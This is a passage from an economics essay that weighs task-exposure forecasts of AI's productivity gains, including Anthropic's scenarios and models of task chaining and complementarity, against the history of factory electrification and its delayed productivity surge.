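Several forecasts fall between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put a range of published inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got estimates of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Their lowest figure is almost the same as Acemoglu's, and their highest is close to Anthropic's TFP estimate.

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief at the OECD estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. They combined exposure and measured time savings with adoption rates, then used a model of the links between industries instead of a simple sum. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani at Goldman Sachs forecast about 1.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

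Most of the forecasters behind these figures draw on the same few exposure scores and the same early experiments, so an error in those would move many of the estimates together.

### Anthropic's growth scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues ran their model with three sets of inputs instead of giving one estimate, and they attached no probabilities to the three sets. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an online version of the model in which readers can enter their own inputs.

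The model separates a task from the individual occasions on which someone does it. Reviewing contracts is a task, and AI may help with some contracts and not others. In mid-2026, by Korinek and colleagues' estimate, AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it on about 10 percent of the occasions when they did them. AI was therefore involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The first figure comes from observed use of Claude and the second is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions:

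| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions when people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for workers per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
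| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year in the model.

The first three rows are the same kind of inputs that Acemoglu used. For the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues give the Hulten calculation as 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the logarithm of the gain on each use. The exact solution is 0.029, so the approximation is off by about a tenth. The product of the three AI inputs is twenty times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. At this scale, the choice of inputs matters far more than the approximation error.

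The modest scenario is nearly the same as Acemoglu's calculation. Both apply to 20 percent of tasks, but the scenario assumes 20 percent use and a saving of 26 percent, while Acemoglu assumes 23 and 27 percent. The main difference is that the scenario's gain arrives by 2030 instead of after ten years.

All three scenarios also assume a much smaller gain per use than Anthropic's conversation data implied. The gain starts at 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and leading firms, about a quarter of the 1.6 from conversations. Even the extreme scenario reaches only 0.80 by 2030. Anthropic's economists thus chose inputs closer to the experimental evidence, and one scenario still produced 15 percent growth.

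They could do so because GDP rises by much more than TFP. When AI takes over work from people, firms need more computers and other equipment to do that work. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI, which adds about 5 percentage points to GDP on top of the 3 from TFP. In the extreme scenario, the stock is 56 percent larger by January 2030, and the extra capital accounts for more than half of the gain in GDP.

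The high growth figures therefore depend on how much investors will build in a few years. Korinek and colleagues assume they will build more than past saving rates would suggest, arguing that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise money for it worldwide.

The growth rates in the table also cover a single year, near the end of a period when AI use is rising fast. In the substantial scenario, AI adds 3.4 points to GDP growth in that year but an average of only about 2 points a year over the four years before 2030. Acemoglu's 0.066 is an average over ten years, so comparing it with 5.4 or 15.4 percent exaggerates the disagreement.

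Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to see which inputs the public would choose. The median answers give a GDP gain close to the substantial scenario's 8 percent, but respondents disagreed widely. For work that suits AI, 49 percent thought AI would at least halve the time needed, while about three in ten expected it to save no time.

### What the sum leaves out

A growth figure calculated from exposure scores leaves out whatever the scores miss, such as the travel insurer's fixed-sum policy. If AI saves the clerk 27 percent of the time spent on letters and translation, that is 4 percent of the day. The policy almost eliminates the need for tasks that took up 75 percent of the day.

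Hulten's theorem could account for the new policy if the forecaster had the right input, because it applies to any small gain in an activity's productivity, whatever the cause, and claims handling is a tiny part of the economy. The forecaster would need to know the cost reduction in claims handling and could then multiply it by the industry's share. With only the exposure scores, the forecaster would enter 4 percent.

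New products are a harder problem, because the theorem weights each activity by its current share of the economy. A product that nobody sells yet has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the forecast, however large the productivity gain.

Korinek and colleagues' model includes new tasks for workers, but only to determine how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital. The new tasks don't directly add to the variety or value of what the economy produces. Creating more of them lowers GDP in the model, because less work shifts to machines and firms invest less. The extreme scenario, which has the fastest growth, assumes that AI creates no new tasks.

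Acemoglu gives several reasons for most of these omissions from the main estimate. One is that the estimate covers only ten years. AI might transform scientific research or lead to important new products, but Acemoglu doubts that these would have large effects on the whole economy in that time.

New tasks can also be harmful. If firms use AI to design more manipulative online advertising, the work generates wages and revenue, so measured GDP can rise while the public is worse off. A forecaster who simply added an allowance for new tasks would count this as a benefit. This is a fair warning about using GDP to measure welfare, but it gives no reason to expect harmful tasks to outnumber useful ones.

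Acemoglu also thinks much larger gains are possible, but only if the AI industry changes direction. Nurses, teachers and electricians could do more difficult work if they had reliable information suited to the problem in front of them. He thinks developers have focused too much on general conversational tools that imitate people, and firms too much on automating what workers already do.

These arguments give more reason to doubt that AI will produce a large gain by the mid-2030s than to doubt that it ever will. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent estimate covers one decade and is based on the savings from early language models and on tasks that firms already had. It is not an upper bound on what AI could add once firms have time to redesign their work.

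## Allowing for tasks that depend on one another

Suppose AI makes the tasks that take up half of a job's working time ten times faster and leaves the other tasks unchanged. The faster tasks now take 5 percent of the original time, so the whole job takes 55 percent as long and the worker finishes it about 1.8 times as fast. If AI made those tasks a hundred times faster, the worker would finish the job only 1.98 times as fast, and the speedup could never exceed 2 while the other tasks took as long as before.

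The unchanged half is now a bottleneck that takes up 91 percent of the worker's day. The logarithmic formula Anthropic used would give 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.15, which implies output more than triples. This is because the formula assumes that the worker still spends half the day on the faster tasks.

Even the figure of 1.8 is right only if speeding up one task doesn't affect the others. In many jobs, changing one task affects how well or how cheaply people can do the rest.

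### When one poor step spoils the product

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled production in which a single poor step ruins the result. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output in the model depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. If ten steps each go right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the products are sound, but if each goes right 95 percent of the time, only about 60 percent are.

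Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, explains a simple version in which the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it.

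Take a job with four tasks and an eight-hour day. The worker spends two hours on each task and does it at quality 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over two tasks. The worker can spend four hours on each of the others, which doubles their quality to 2. The result depends on how well AI does its share:

| Quality of AI's work | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 2 × 2 = 1.96 |
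| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 × 2 = 0.64 |

A forecaster who adds up time savings would record four hours saved in every row. That would suggest that output doubles, an estimate that is too low for the first row and far too high for the last.

In general, when AI takes over *k* of *n* tasks, output rises if

AI's quality ÷ the worker's earlier quality > ((*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*)^((*n* − *k*) ÷ *k*)

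For two tasks out of four, the threshold is 0.5, so AI can do its tasks noticeably worse than the worker did and still raise output. But the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time is generous. A clerk who spends four hours on a letter instead of two does not write one that is twice as good. If extra time brings diminishing returns, the gains are smaller and AI has to do its tasks better to keep output from falling.

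When output rises, the worker's labour can become more valuable even though AI does half the job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks complement one another, exposure scores that add up tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces. They also find that automating one task changes the return on automating the next. A firm may therefore change little while AI gradually improves, and then automate several tasks at once.

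More valuable labour does not guarantee more jobs. In an example from the essay in Imas's newsletter, ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. The firm needs only one worker if customers want no more calculators than before, but it may hire if the lower price attracts enough new buyers.

Tasks can also depend on one another through learning. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell (2026) considers jobs in which doing one task makes people better at related ones. A claims clerk, for example, might go on reading police reports that AI could summarize, because reading them teaches the clerk to recognize a false claim. Because workers keep doing some tasks for practice, automating the first few in such a group adds little or nothing to output in Trammell's model, while automating the rest adds more.

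### Why the order of steps matters

Handing work back and forth between people and AI takes effort, since someone has to give instructions and check the results. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects work done as a sequence of steps. If AI does one step alone, a person checks that step. If AI does several adjacent steps, which the paper calls a chain, a person only has to check the final result.

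A longer chain is more likely to go wrong, because AI has to get every step right. The worker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, so the expected time is

time to instruct AI and check the last step ÷ (chance of success on each step, multiplied together)

Suppose two travel insurers handle a claim in the same six steps. AI is good at three of them: translating the police report, listing the amounts on the receipts and summarizing the claim. Each of these three takes a clerk 10 minutes by hand. Instructing AI and checking its work takes 4 minutes per attempt, and AI succeeds nine times out of ten, so each step takes an average of 4.4 minutes, including retries. That is less than half the original time, so the three steps count as exposed under the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues.

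The other three steps are judging whether the customer's story is plausible, deducting for wear and agreeing the payment. Each takes the clerk 6 minutes by hand. AI succeeds only three times in ten, and each attempt takes 3.5 minutes to check. Using AI would therefore take 11.7 minutes per step on average, so the clerk keeps doing these steps by hand.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Translate, judge, list, deduct, summarize, agree | Translate, list, summarize, judge, deduct, agree |
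| How the clerk uses AI | Three separate steps, each checked | One chain of three steps, checked once |
| Minutes on AI's steps | 3 × 4.4 = 13.3 | 4 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.5 |
| Minutes on the other steps | 18 | 18 |
| Total, compared with 48 by hand | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Time saved | 35% | 51% |

Half of each insurer's steps are exposed. Adding up the three separate savings gives 35 percent for both, which is right for insurer A and too low for insurer B. Insurer A could match insurer B by reordering its steps, without any improvement in AI.

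The order of steps can also determine whether a firm uses AI at all. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI is less reliable and its work takes longer to check. If two easy steps alternate with two hard ones, the cheapest choice is to do everything by hand, but if the easy steps are next to each other, it is cheaper to give both to AI.

Chaining can even lead a firm to give AI a step that a person does better. In another of their examples, a person is faster at the middle one of three steps, but AI is reliable at the steps on either side. Letting AI do all three and checking the result once takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whoever is faster at it. Someone scoring the middle step by itself would call it unexposed, even though giving it to AI saves time in this example.

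These savings depend on the final check, which Demirer and colleagues assume catches every failure and takes no longer for a long chain than for a single step. They note that chains would still be worthwhile if each extra step added a little checking time. But if reviewers miss errors, as they do in the *Queue & AI* model, they have fewer chances in a long chain to notice a mistake before it causes rework.

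The model also implies that steady progress in AI brings uneven gains. In a two-step example, doing both steps by hand takes 14 units of time. As AI's success rate on the easier step rises from 50 to about 92 percent, the time falls to around 10. Chaining both steps then becomes worthwhile, and the remaining improvement to 100 percent cuts the time to 4. A forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier gains would greatly underestimate the later ones.

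### Evidence for chaining

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on two data sets. In the first data set, each O\*NET occupation is a workflow. They took exposure from Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, and took actual AI use from Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. O\*NET does not record the order in which people do tasks, so Demirer and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put the tasks in the most reasonable order.

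The second set comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members document the steps of business processes such as procurement in the order people carry them out. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups. These records have no information on AI, so Demirer and colleagues matched each step to the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4 percent were marked as done with AI, compared with 13 percent of O\*NET tasks.

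| Prediction | O\*NET occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI's steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in random orderings |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the one before or after | 11 percentage points more likely; 4 to 6 points with controls for type of occupation or activity | Too few cases to test |
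| AI does fewer steps where exposed steps are more scattered | No detectable effect | AI's share lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scatter |

The first result fits the theory, but an average run of 1.45 steps means more than half of the runs are only one step long. The second could partly reflect occupations whose workers use AI for everything. However, AI use two steps away made no clear difference once controls were added, which suggests that it matters whether steps are next to each other.

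The third prediction bears most directly on forecasts, but the evidence for it is mixed. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues reported that scattered exposure reduced AI use at the level of whole jobs. In the October 2026 revision, they no longer detect this effect in the O\*NET data. They argue that it shows up only where people recorded the true order of the steps. That is plausible, but the rough matching weakens the business-process data. All three results are associations, and none shows that rearranging a workflow would change how much people use AI.

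The share of exposed steps also predicted AI use in both data sets, so the order of steps adds information to exposure scores but doesn't replace them.

### Average and concentrated exposure

How exposure is divided among tasks also matters, whatever their order. Two jobs could each have ten equally important tasks and an average exposure of 20 percent. In the first, AI does a fifth of the work on every task, while in the second it does two tasks completely and cannot help with the other eight. Workers in the second job can move their time to those eight tasks, but workers in the first have no unexposed tasks to move to.

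In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) build a model around this difference. In their model, higher average exposure reduces demand for an occupation, but for a given average, demand is higher if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. A modest customer-service chatbot affects nearly everything an agent does, so it reduces demand for agents. Software that files expense reports gives people more time for the rest of their work.

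To test the model, Hampole and colleagues used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles of people at publicly traded companies. They used a language model to search the job descriptions for specific uses of AI and found more than a million. They then compared the wording of each use with the wording of O\*NET tasks. When an employee of JP Morgan described working on models that forecast lending risk, for example, the closest matches were tasks done by credit analysts. Because the measure is based on what each firm used AI for, the same occupation can have different exposure at different companies.

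Firms that adopt AI tend to be growing anyway, so simply comparing them with other firms is misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore looked at where each firm usually hires. A company that often recruits from another with many AI developers is likely to acquire AI skills whether or not its own business is growing.

They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure reduces an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14 percent, while the same rise in concentration increases it by about 8 percent. In firms' job postings, a one-standard-deviation rise in a task's exposure reduced demand for related skills by 4.5 percent.

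Firms that used AI also became more productive and employed more people overall. Taking this growth into account, Hampole and colleagues find that the most exposed jobs slightly increased their share of total employment relative to less exposed ones. A forecaster who looked only at average exposure would have predicted a decline.

The data end in 2023 and mostly cover older kinds of machine learning, so these effects may differ in size for generative AI. The measure also assumes that if an AI use resembles a task, it replaces labour in that task, although the AI might help the worker instead.

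The pattern seems to be much older than AI. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compared patents with the tasks of US occupations in each decade since 1850. Employment grew more slowly in occupations with high average exposure, but the slowdown was smaller where that exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. The results were broadly consistent across periods except for 1880 to 1920, when occupation definitions changed. Because official task descriptions do not go back to 1850, Liu and colleagues had a language model with web search write the task lists for every decade. They could check these lists against official descriptions only from 1940 on, so the earlier evidence is less certain.

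### New combinations of tasks in freelance work

Firms can also change which tasks belong to a job. In the long-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm with broad jobs needs workers with many skills and pays for those skills even when a task doesn't need them, as when a professor earns a professor's wage while wiping the board. With narrow jobs, the firm loses time whenever one worker hands work to another. AI can reduce both the extra wages and the lost time, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

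Freelance projects offer an early view because clients choose a new set of tasks for each one. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI and Upwork, studied postings on Upwork's online freelance marketplace. They sorted the requested work into more than 400 standard tasks and compared AI-related postings with the rest.

AI-related postings averaged only slightly more tasks than other postings (3.35 compared with 3.19), but the combinations of tasks differed more. Chin and colleagues call a pair of tasks uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 postings before the generative-AI era. On average, uncommon pairs made up 8.4 percent of the pairs in an AI-related posting and 2.4 percent in other postings.

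Nearly all the uncommon pairs in AI-related postings joined two tasks that clients had often requested separately. The largest group combined an AI task with a traditional one, such as AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Part of the difference comes from the comparison itself, because postings that ask for AI skills are likely to include pairs that few clients wanted before. Chin and colleagues caution that the results do not show that AI is broadly causing traditional tasks to recombine.

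AI-related projects were also larger. Within the same category and month, fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher. Clients may be using AI to attempt more ambitious projects, but they may also have chosen AI specialists for projects that were already large.

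A simple exposure-based forecast did better for some kinds of freelance work. Content writing is common in ChatGPT conversations, and postings for it fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. The same pattern held in 43 of 63 categories of work, with those more prominent in ChatGPT use losing share on Upwork and those less prominent gaining it.

### Jobs with the same score

AI can therefore affect two jobs with the same exposure score very differently. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares management consultants with long-haul truck drivers. Consultants have many exposed tasks, but they also talk to clients, coordinate teams and make strategic judgements, and AI can give them more time for this work. Truck drivers have lower exposure, but most of their work is driving, so little of the job would remain if automated driving became reliable.

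Firms also have more reason to automate the last human task in a job. If a firm spends $10 million to automate a task, it saves the worker's whole wage when that task is the only one left, but it must keep paying the worker when 19 other tasks still need a person. A low exposure score is therefore little protection for someone whose job consists mostly of one task.

The case of accountants shows how a high score can mislead. In 2013 Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 percent. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them and projects 5 percent growth by 2034, but a 6 percent decline for bookkeeping and accounting clerks. Accountants interpret tax law for particular clients, sign audits that banks rely on and bear legal responsibility for the result. Their calculations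 are hard to separate from these duties. Clerks mostly record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which are easier tasks to automate.

It can be unclear even whether wages will rise or fall. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson to explain why. If software takes over the routine part of a clerk's job, the remaining work may require more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the most expert part, more people can do the job, and employment may rise while wages fall.

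Gans suggests pairing exposure scores with records of how workers spend their time before and after adopting AI, measures of the quality of the remaining work, and job postings that show new roles. Without such data, a forecaster does not know which jobs resemble those at insurer A and which resemble those at insurer B.

The errors won't necessarily cancel out across the economy. While AI is unreliable, people have to check each step, and bottlenecks and failed attempts can make the sum of task savings overstate the total gain. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to handle longer chains of steps as it becomes more reliable. Many firms could then find it worthwhile to hand over whole chains, and the same sum could understate the gain.

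## Testing the method on factory electrification

Unlike the two travel insurers, who could put their steps in any order, a factory owner in 1890 had to place machines where the power was. Electric motors removed this constraint, and economists often cite them as a technology whose largest gains came when factories reorganized. The case also provides a test of the task-based method, because historians know roughly what savings electricity was expected to bring and what manufacturers gained from it. They still disagree about why the gains took so long.

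### From line shafts to single motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories drove their machines before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which therefore stood in parallel rows. In tall buildings, belts also ran between floors through holes in the ceilings, which could let fire spread.

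The whole network of shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the factory stopped. Workers also had to fill thousands of drip oilers and shorten the belts as they stretched.

Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, at first usually to replace only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors in the basement turned the old shafts, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The electricity came from a dam upriver, so a mill no longer had to stand next to its source of power, but the looms at Taftville stayed where they were.

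In the 1890s some engineers began driving each group of machines with its own motor and short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops. A short shaft could point in any direction, so machines that did related work could stand together. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building. Belts from a central shaft could hardly have reached those wings. Group drive also let one department work overtime without turning the shafts in all the others. Without belt holes in the walls and floors, fires spread less easily, and many manufacturers paid lower insurance premiums.

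The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move through any part of the building and skylights could let in daylight. Machines ran at steadier speeds because belts no longer slipped. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Owners could extend a building without rehanging shafts, and a broken motor stopped only one machine.

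Unit drive also changed factory buildings. David and Wright explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that it made single-storey factories practical, with materials flowing from one end to the other. The walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafting.

Electric motors supplied a growing share of the capacity for driving machinery in US manufacturing:

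| Year | Electric share |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

These figures don't distinguish a motor that turned an old line shaft from one that drove a single lathe, so they measure how far electricity had spread but not how far factories had reorganized. Nobody collected figures on the type of drive, but Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the supply of power that unit drive became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

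### A forecast from 1900

A hypothetical analyst in 1900 estimates the effect of electric motors the way today's forecasters estimate the effect of AI. The inputs to this forecast come from Devine.

The analyst starts with the activity that motors can improve, which is driving machinery. This made up less than a tenth of the cost of production, and probably about a twentieth. For the saving, the analyst uses the promises of electrical suppliers. An engineer at one of them, Crocker-Wheeler, recalled that many factories had bought motors because the company promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 percent. The analyst multiplies the share by the saving, as Hulten's theorem allows for small improvements:

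- Low estimate: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01
- High estimate: 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

Production costs should therefore fall by 1 to 3 percent.

This is generous, because it applies the saving on coal to the whole cost of driving machinery. Fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so a 20 to 60 percent saving on fuel alone would cut those costs by 0.1 to 1.8 percent. Unit drive also needed more equipment. A motor driving a whole group of machines could be fairly small because the machines rarely all needed full power at once, but individual motors for the same machines often had five to seven times as much capacity in total.

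A more careful analyst might have scored the factory's tasks one by one. Filling oilers and tightening belts would have counted as exposed, since a machine with its own motor needs little of either. Carrying materials would have scored zero, because the motors drove the machines but didn't carry materials to them. Yet Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites an estimate by the economist Harry Jerome that handling materials took more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. In Jerome's surveys, which David and Wright also use, rearranging factories widely reduced this cost, so the analyst would have missed a large saving.

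The analyst would also have had to assume how long adoption would take. If they had assumed universal adoption in ten years, as Anthropic did for AI, the forecast gain would have been 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year until 1910. But by 1909, motors provided only a quarter of factories' drive capacity, and many of those motors still turned line shafts.

### What manufacturers gained

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, summarized reports from manufacturers that had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said the company would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

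For manufacturing as a whole, the surge came much later. David and Wright report that TFP in the sector grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. TFP rose 76 percent over that decade. Factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work and 8 percent more capital.

TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Since 1879, factories had been adding machines and buildings faster than they increased output, but in the 1920s capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups. One would expect this if manufacturers were building lighter factories without shafts and moving materials through them faster.

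Damron cites two growth-accounting studies, which divide growth among its possible sources. They attribute only a quarter to a half of the decade's TFP growth to electrification. Since TFP grew 76 percent in total, those shares imply that electrification raised it by 15 to 33 percent, allowing for compounding.

| Measure | Gain | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from 1900 | Costs 1–3% lower | Cheaper driving of machinery |
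| Manufacturers' reports in 1901 | Output 20–30% higher | All changes at plants that had switched |
| Manufacturing TFP, 1919–29 | 76% higher | All causes |
| Part credited to electricity | 15–33% higher | Electricity's share in growth accounting |

The comparison is rough because the manufacturers in Crocker's summary had chosen to switch, and those with good results had more reason to report them. The manufacturers also did not compare themselves with similar factories that kept their steam engines, and some may have bought better machines at the same time.

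Higher output also lowers unit cost by a smaller percentage, because a factory that makes 25 percent more goods needs about 25 percent more materials. If materials were half the cost of production, getting 20 to 30 percent more output from the same workers and machines would reduce the cost of each item by 8 to 12 percent, which is still well above the forecast.

The 76 percent figure comes from estimates John Kendrick published in 1961. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, made new estimates for 38 industries and found lower TFP growth than economists had thought. They also found that the great inventions of the period, including electricity, mattered less than Robert Gordon had argued. Damron cites this study as one of two growth-accounting sources, so applying its share to Kendrick's higher total probably exaggerates electricity's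 contribution.

It is also hard to decide which changes to credit to electricity. Ford's moving assembly line spread through American industry in the 1920s, partly because the company openly explained how it worked. An assembly line is easier to power through wires than through shafts, so a historian could reasonably credit its gains to electricity or to a separate invention. Growth accounting can't settle this, because it doesn't show what manufacturers would have done without electric power.

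### Paul David's explanation of the delay

By 1919 manufacturers had been using electric motors for about 36 years. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the electric dynamo with the computer and argued that such a delay is normal when a technology requires firms to reorganize how they work.

In David and Wright's account, a factory owner with a sound building, a working steam engine and many feet of shafting had little reason to scrap them. Adding a few motors to the old system brought only part of the benefit of electrification, because the machines stayed in their rows. The full benefit required a new layout and often a new building. Many firms got the chance to build one only in the 1920s, when investment was high.

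Machine tool makers also had to change their products. Devine reports that by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their product line for individual motors. One engineer complained that industry needed a complete redesign of the tools. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Managers' understanding of electricity changed slowly too. In the early 1890s most saw it as a way to bring power to the factory. Some engineers then argued that it was a better way to distribute power inside the factory, and manufacturers commonly saw it as a way to increase production only later. The earlier change from water to steam had not required this rethinking, because a steam engine turned the same shafts as a water wheel.

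David and Wright add two causes from outside the factory. One is cheap power from utilities. Factories bought the electricity for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent in 1919. The real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially after 1914–17, in part because power stations were larger. Politics also contributed, because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments and could attract investors to build regional networks.

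The other change was that labour became more expensive. More than a million Europeans a year had come to the United States in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted this immigration, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers, and they increasingly hired high-school graduates who could learn a succession of routines. David and Wright argue that growth in the 1920s was so fast because these changes coincided with the spread of unit drive.

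David and Wright find some support in Britain, which built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, and capital per unit of output fell in every industry group. The pattern resembles the American one, but the acceleration was much smaller. They suspect that American employers were better prepared for high wages and had a larger supply of suitably educated workers.

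All of this is plausible, but the causes are hard to separate in national figures. Old factories, expensive electricity and cheap labour all held manufacturers back before the war, and all three eased within a few years of each other. Researchers have since looked for places where factories could get cheap electricity much earlier.

### Rapid gains near hydropower

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) questions whether reorganization caused the delay. It argues that many manufacturers may have gained little from electricity at first because it was too expensive or they couldn't get it.

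The test, revised in 2024, relies on hydroelectric plants. These produced cheap electricity, but sending it far was too expensive in the early years. Factories within about 70 kilometres of a plant therefore had an advantage, especially in industries that needed a lot of power, such as flour milling and iron and steel.

Fiszbein and colleagues measure each industry's power use per unit of output in 1890, before motors were common. They then compare industries with high and low power use within counties near hydropower and within counties farther away. A county that grew quickly because of a good port would not distort the result, since the port would help both kinds of industry. The data come from the censuses of 1890 to 1940 and cover 142 industries in 134 urban areas, between a third and half of US manufacturing in most years.

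By 1900, being near hydropower had raised output per worker by about 4 percent in an industry with fairly high power use, compared with one with fairly low use. By 1920 the difference was about 11 percent, and it stayed there until 1940. No such difference existed in 1880.

The affected industries also reorganized quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a larger share of production workers. By 1910 they employed people in a wider variety of occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that reorganizing was easier than economists had supposed.

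They also explain why earlier researchers found a long delay. When they compare industries nationally and ignore location, the gains from electricity appear only in 1930, because national figures average the few places where factories could buy cheap power with the many where they couldn't.

This evidence is much better than anything David had in 1990, but it leaves some doubt about the size and timing of the gains. The map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912. When Fiszbein and colleagues instead use a list of 44 plants from 1900, the results are much noisier. They still find gains by 1920, but it is less certain that the gains began early.

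Output is also measured in dollars, so output per worker can rise when firms charge more. Output per worker rose quickly in places and industries with large firms. Where firms were small, output and employment both grew, but output per worker did not clearly rise until 1940. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms kept prices high as their energy costs fell. Some of the measured productivity gain may therefore be higher profit margins.

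Finally, their method removes each industry's national growth, so it cannot detect a gain shared by the whole country. If unit drive raised productivity everywhere in the 1920s, the gap between places near and far from hydropower would have stayed the same, which is what they find after 1920. Firms with cheap power could have gained early from group drive, while the nationwide surge came later with unit drive and utility power. David and Wright may therefore be right about the 1920s even if they overestimated how long a well-placed factory needed to adapt.

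### Evidence from individual factories

The US government destroyed most of the individual factory records from this period, but North Carolina published its own. Damron uses them to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent.

Damron compares each mill before and after it electrified, and accounts for general trends by comparing it with mills that did not electrify at the same time. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 9 percent. This method accounts for lasting differences between mills, such as a good location, but not for other changes that coincided with electrification, such as a new manager.

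Electrified mills installed more spindles and more horsepower per worker, but these explain little of the gain. The mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and the value of their output per pound of cotton did not clearly rise. Damron concludes that manufacturers must have arranged their machines better. The state's reports don't describe floor plans, so Damron inferred this by ruling out other explanations.

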